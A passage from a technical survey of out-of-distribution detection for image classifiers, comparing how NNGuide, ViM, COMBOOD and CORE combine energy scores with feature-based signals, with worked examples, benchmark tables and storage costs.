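1. Compute the penultimate features of a random 1% of the training images and normalise them.
2. Multiply each stored vector by the energy score of its image.

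Scoring a new image takes four steps:

1. Compute the image's energy score and its normalised features.
2. Take the dot product of these features with every stored vector. Each result is the stored image's energy times its cosine similarity to the new image.
3. Average the k largest results, with k = 10.
4. Multiply this average by the new image's energy.

The images with the largest products are not always the nearest ones. A stored image with an energy of 20 and a cosine of 0.6 has a product of 12, while one with an energy of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 has a product of 9. This weighting is meant to reduce the influence of outliers in the training data.

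In the cat-and-truck example, suppose the ten selected images are all typical cats with an energy of 10. Another typical cat then scores 10 × 10 × 1 = 100. The short input scores only 31 because of its low energy. The in-between and sideways inputs have cosines of 0.77 and 0.71, so they score 75 and 64. A threshold of 80 rejects all three but accepts the look-alike, which scores 100.

The table gives the FPR95 of NNGuide and its two components with an ImageNet ResNet-50.

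| OOD dataset | Energy | kNN | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 20.98 | 37.53 | 12.02 |
| SUN | 47.05 | 54.57 | 31.62 |
| Places | 51.15 | 63.34 | 38.88 |
| OpenImage-O | 41.56 | 40.77 | 31.60 |
| Textures | 39.31 | 17.45 | 24.93 |
| **Average** | 40.01 | 42.73 | 27.81 |

NNGuide beats both of its components, energy and kNN, on four datasets. On Textures, it does worse than kNN, probably because energy is much weaker there. Its average AUROC is 92.89%, compared with 90.80% for energy and 90.19% for kNN, a smaller improvement than its reduction in FPR95.

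This network was probably the one that Sun and colleagues trained with supervised contrastive learning (SupCon). It came from their public code, and its accuracy of 78.73% is close to the 79.10% they reported for SupCon. If so, these results suggest that energy gained at least as much from SupCon as kNN did. On the four datasets that both studies used, energy's average FPR95 is 39.6%, compared with 58.4% for the earlier cross-entropy network.

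Park and colleagues also tested simpler combinations on this network. Multiplying energy by the ordinary kNN similarity gave an average FPR95 of 33.5%, and adding them gave 34.0%, so the product achieves about half of NNGuide's improvement over energy. The average from step 3 reached 30.3% without using the new image's logits. Much of the benefit on this network therefore comes from weighting the stored images by their energy. This weighting mattered less on a RegNet, a convolutional network, where leaving it out raised FPR95 only from 16.5% to 17.8%.

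NNGuide also beat both components on the RegNet, where energy had an FPR95 of 24.7% and kNN 31.3%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its FPR95 was 64.6%, only slightly better than energy's 66.3%. Park and colleagues attribute this to weaker features and logits, since NNGuide depends on both. Activation shaping can improve NNGuide further. With *ReAct*, its average FPR95 on ImageNet was 19.7% over four datasets, compared with 32.7% for energy with *ReAct*.

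The method has a theoretical guarantee for images far from the training data. If an image's feature vector is at least 90 degrees from every stored vector, its score cannot be positive. This guarantee is of little use for a ResNet, because its features are non-negative and so the angle between two feature vectors is never more than 90 degrees.

### ViM

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines energy with a feature signal that requires no neighbour search. It finds the main directions in which training features lie and measures how much of a new feature vector falls outside them. This signal detects inputs like the sideways one in the example, even if their logits look normal.

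The method works as follows:

1. Shift the features so that the last layer needs no added constants.
2. Find the main directions of the training features. For a network with 2,048 features, keep 1,000 directions.
3. Remove the part of the new vector that lies in these directions. The length of what remains is the residual.
4. Multiply the residual by a constant α, so that its average on training images equals the average top logit.
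5. Add the result to the list of logits as an extra "unknown" class, and use its softmax probability as the OOD score.

Suppose the average top logit is 12 and the average residual is 3, so α is 4. An image with a residual of 3 and an energy score of 12.5 gets an extra logit of 12 and an OOD probability of 0.38. If the residual rises to 5, the extra logit is 20 and the probability is above 0.99. An image with a residual of 2 but an energy score of 6 has a probability of 0.88, so weak logits can also lead the detector to reject an image.

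Ranking images by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by a simple difference:

ViM score = α × residual − energy score

The table gives AUROC on BiT, a large ResNet variant trained on ImageNet-1K.

| OOD dataset | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 81.09 | 97.66 | 98.92 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59 | 81.57 | 83.87 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.77 | 80.58 | 91.54 |
| iNaturalist | 84.47 | 76.76 | 89.30 |
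| **Average** | 78.48 | 84.14 | 90.91 |

ViM beats both of its components on every dataset. Its lead over the better component is largest on OpenImage-O and iNaturalist, where neither component is very strong. But two other detectors beat ViM on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual is less informative there, since it averages 4.65, compared with 8.16 on Textures.

Later comparisons are less favourable to ViM. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested ordinary near- and far-OOD images on four ImageNet networks. ViM averaged 85.4% AUROC, against 83.5% for kNN and 80.7% for energy. Its lead over energy came entirely from the two transformers, and energy was slightly better on both convolutional networks. GEN, which uses only the output probabilities, averaged 86.2%, so a better logit-based score can help as much as adding information from the features.

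Gursoy and Mansard's own detector combines energy with how close the image is to a decision boundary and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. They designed it mainly for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool the classifier. On ordinary OOD images, its AUROC averaged only 82.7%. Removing the flip-and-crop signal slightly raised AUROC on both convolutional networks, so adding signals does not always improve detection.

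### COMBOOD

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2024), in *COMBOOD*, combine two feature signals and use no logits. The first is the ordinary kNN distance between normalised penultimate features. The second comes from every activation layer of the network:

1. Record the largest and smallest value entering each activation layer.
2. Transform these extreme values to make their distributions more symmetrical, and put them on a common scale.
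3. Fit one bell-shaped distribution to the extreme values of the training images.
4. Measure how far a new image's extreme values are from the centre, using a Mahalanobis distance.

The final score adds the logarithms of the two signals:

COMBOOD score = −√n × log(kNN distance) + log(estimated density of the extreme values)

Here n is the number of penultimate features. With 512 features, halving the kNN distance raises the score by about 15.7.

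Rajasekaran and colleagues argue that the signals should complement each other because earlier layers may contain information that the penultimate features have lost, and because the extreme values restore some of the magnitude information that normalisation removes.

The table shows the AUROC of each signal and of their combination. The ImageNet rows use an older grouping, in which iNaturalist and OpenImage-O count as near-OOD.

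| ID dataset | OOD group | kNN | Extreme values | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 90.64 | 84.77 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 92.96 | 90.50 | 94.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.18 | 70.82 | 78.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 82.40 | 79.47 | 85.86 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 80.81 | 62.77 | 81.38 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 98.01 | 88.18 | 98.44 |

On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, the extreme values are a weak signal, and adding them to kNN makes detection worse. On far-OOD data, the improvement comes from textures and from house numbers, where AUROC rises from 84.15% to 97.69%. COMBOOD does worse than kNN on handwritten digits and scenes.

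### CORE

CORE, by Yang and colleagues, replaces the neighbour search with one stored direction per class. It scores a new image in five steps:

1. Find the predicted class and its weight vector in the last layer.
2. Split the feature vector into a part along that weight vector and a remainder at right angles to it.
3. Compute the energy score from the logits.
4. Compute the cosine between the remainder and the average direction of the remainders for that class in the training data.
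5. Standardise the two scores using their means and standard deviations on the training data, and add them.

In the cat-and-truck example, a typical cat has the features (10, 1, 0). Subtracting the part along the cat weights, (10, 0, 0), leaves a remainder of (0, 1, 0). The sideways input (9, 1, 9) has the remainder (0, 1, 9), whose cosine with the typical cat's remainder is only 0.11, so CORE can detect it despite its high energy. The in-between input (9, 9, 0) has the remainder (0, 9, 0), whose cosine is 1 because cosine ignores length. Its energy is also high, so CORE accepts an image that kNN would reject.

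The table gives AUROC, averaged over two networks for CIFAR-100 and three for ImageNet. The main comparison by Yang and colleagues uses only 1% of the ImageNet training data, which puts kNN and COMBOOD at a severe disadvantage. The last column gives results with the full training set.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 1% of training data | ImageNet, all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 78.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
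| kNN | 81.2 | 67.1 | 81.1 |
| ViM | 79.4 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| NNGuide | 80.3 | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| COMBOOD | 86.4 | 76.5 | 85.3 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 81.0 | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| CORE | 81.5 | 87.2 | 87.9 |

In the main comparison, CORE averages 84.9% over all five networks, followed by NNGuide at 83.0%, ViM at 81.6%, energy at 80.6% and kNN at 72.7%. With all the training data, kNN rises to 81.1% and CORE to 85.3%, so CORE's lead over kNN shrinks from 12.2 points to 4.2. COMBOOD then has the highest average of these scores, at 85.8%.

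COMBOOD's result depends partly on the choice of test datasets. With a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, it reaches 99.0% on LSUN and 98.5% on iSUN, though these scores may partly reflect the resizing artefacts mentioned earlier. Without these two datasets, COMBOOD's lead over kNN on this network falls from 6.2 points to 4.2.

CORE's result on the ImageNet ResNet-50 also depends on one questionable dataset, ImageNet-O, whose images were selected to fool a ResNet-50 with a softmax detector. Over all eight OOD datasets, CORE averages 86.7% and NNGuide 85.9%. Over the other seven, NNGuide averages 86.6% and CORE 85.8%, while SCALE, an activation-shaping method that stores no training features, reaches 87.3%.

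### Whether the two parts fail independently

Yang and colleagues argue that CORE's two scores fail almost independently because the two parts of the feature vector are at right angles. This geometry does not guarantee statistical independence, because an unusual image can affect both parts at once. Energy also depends on the remainder, which contributes to the logits of the other classes. For example, the in-between input's remainder, (0, 9, 0), produces the whole truck logit.

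As evidence, the CORE paper reports a correlation of 0.30 on a ResNet-18 with house numbers as OOD data, and 0.40 on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-O. A correlation of 0.40 would normally indicate moderate dependence, but these figures appear to combine ID and OOD images, which raises the correlation because both scores tend to be higher for ID images. In an equal mix of ID and OOD images, two normally distributed scores that are independent within each group and have an AUROC of 80% each would have a correlation of about 0.26.

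Correlations within each group are therefore more informative. The table compares them with the AUROC of each component and of CORE.

| Network and ID dataset | Correlation, ID | Correlation, OOD | Energy | Cosine | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.15 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
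| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.10 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.06 | 0.05 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 |

CORE beats its better component on all five networks, by 1.8 to 3.6 points, so the two signals complement each other. The correlations are close to zero on three networks, but they are clearly nonzero on the WideResNet and among ID images on the ResNet-50.

Low correlation also does not predict where combining scores helps most. The WideResNet has the highest correlation and the largest gain. On the ViT, the correlations are near zero and the bell-curve calculation gives an AUROC of about 88%, but CORE reaches only 84.3%. The calculation is rough, because real scores may not follow bell curves and these AUROCs are averages over eight datasets. Still, the shortfall is a reason to doubt that near-zero correlation means independent failures.

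Counting the OOD images that both scores accept would be a more direct test. If each score accepts 60% of them at its threshold and their errors are independent, both would accept 36%. A much higher share would mean that the scores tend to miss the same images.

NNGuide's two signals are more strongly correlated, at 0.75 on the ResNet-18. Even so, its average AUROC on that network is 81.5%, only 0.6 points below CORE's.

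### What each method stores

The table gives approximate storage for ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

| Method | Stored data | Size |
|---|---|---|
| NNGuide | Features of 1% of the training images, multiplied by their energy | 105 MB |
| ViM | The directions outside the main subspace and the constant α | 8 MB |
| COMBOOD | Features of all the training images, and the mean and covariance of the extreme values | 10.5 GB |
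| CORE | One direction per class and four numbers for standardising the scores | 8 MB |

NNGuide has to search its stored features for every image, just as kNN does. Yang and colleagues measured 0.34 ms per image for this search, compared with about 0.01 ms for ViM and less than 0.001 ms for CORE. COMBOOD also has to read values from every activation layer, which requires access to the network's internals.

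NNGuide and CORE need to store only a small fraction of the training data. On the three ImageNet networks, using all the training data instead of 1% changed CORE's AUROC by at most 0.8 points and NNGuide's by at most 1.3. Either method is therefore practical for operators who cannot store or search the full training set.

### What combining cannot recover

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that combining scores cannot supply information that the features lack. NNGuide, ViM and CORE therefore still miss out-of-distribution inputs whose features resemble those of in-distribution inputs. COMBOOD is a partial exception because it uses earlier layers, which may retain differences that the penultimate features have lost.

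In the paper's experiments, adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score improved detection on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the single scores either. These results show that not every combination works, but they do not rule out better ones, such as NNGuide or CORE.

If the objection is right, combining should help least when OOD images closely resemble the training classes. We can test this with the AUROCs in the table, which come from Yang and colleagues. The OOD images come from CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 networks and from SSB-hard for the ImageNet networks. The ImageNet detectors that need training data use 1% of it.

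| Network and ID dataset | Energy | ViM | NNGuide | COMBOOD | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.2 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.7 | 72.3 | 78.2 | 70.2 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.3 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 71.5 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 52.5 | 70.1 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 79.1 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 70.7 | 83.1 |

Energy alone beats CORE on four of the five networks and COMBOOD on all five. NNGuide beats energy on two, by less than one point each. The only substantial gain over energy is CORE's four-point lead on the Swin transformer, which is hard to interpret because SSB-hard is contaminated with images that show ID classes. A perfect detector should score roughly 79% on this set, but CORE scores 83.1%, so some of its apparent successes may be rejections of those images.

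NINCO is a better test because every image in it was inspected. On this near-OOD set, CORE beats energy by 3.0 points on the ResNet-50, 5.7 on the ViT and 6.5 on the Swin transformer, so the features must contain information about these images that energy alone does not capture.
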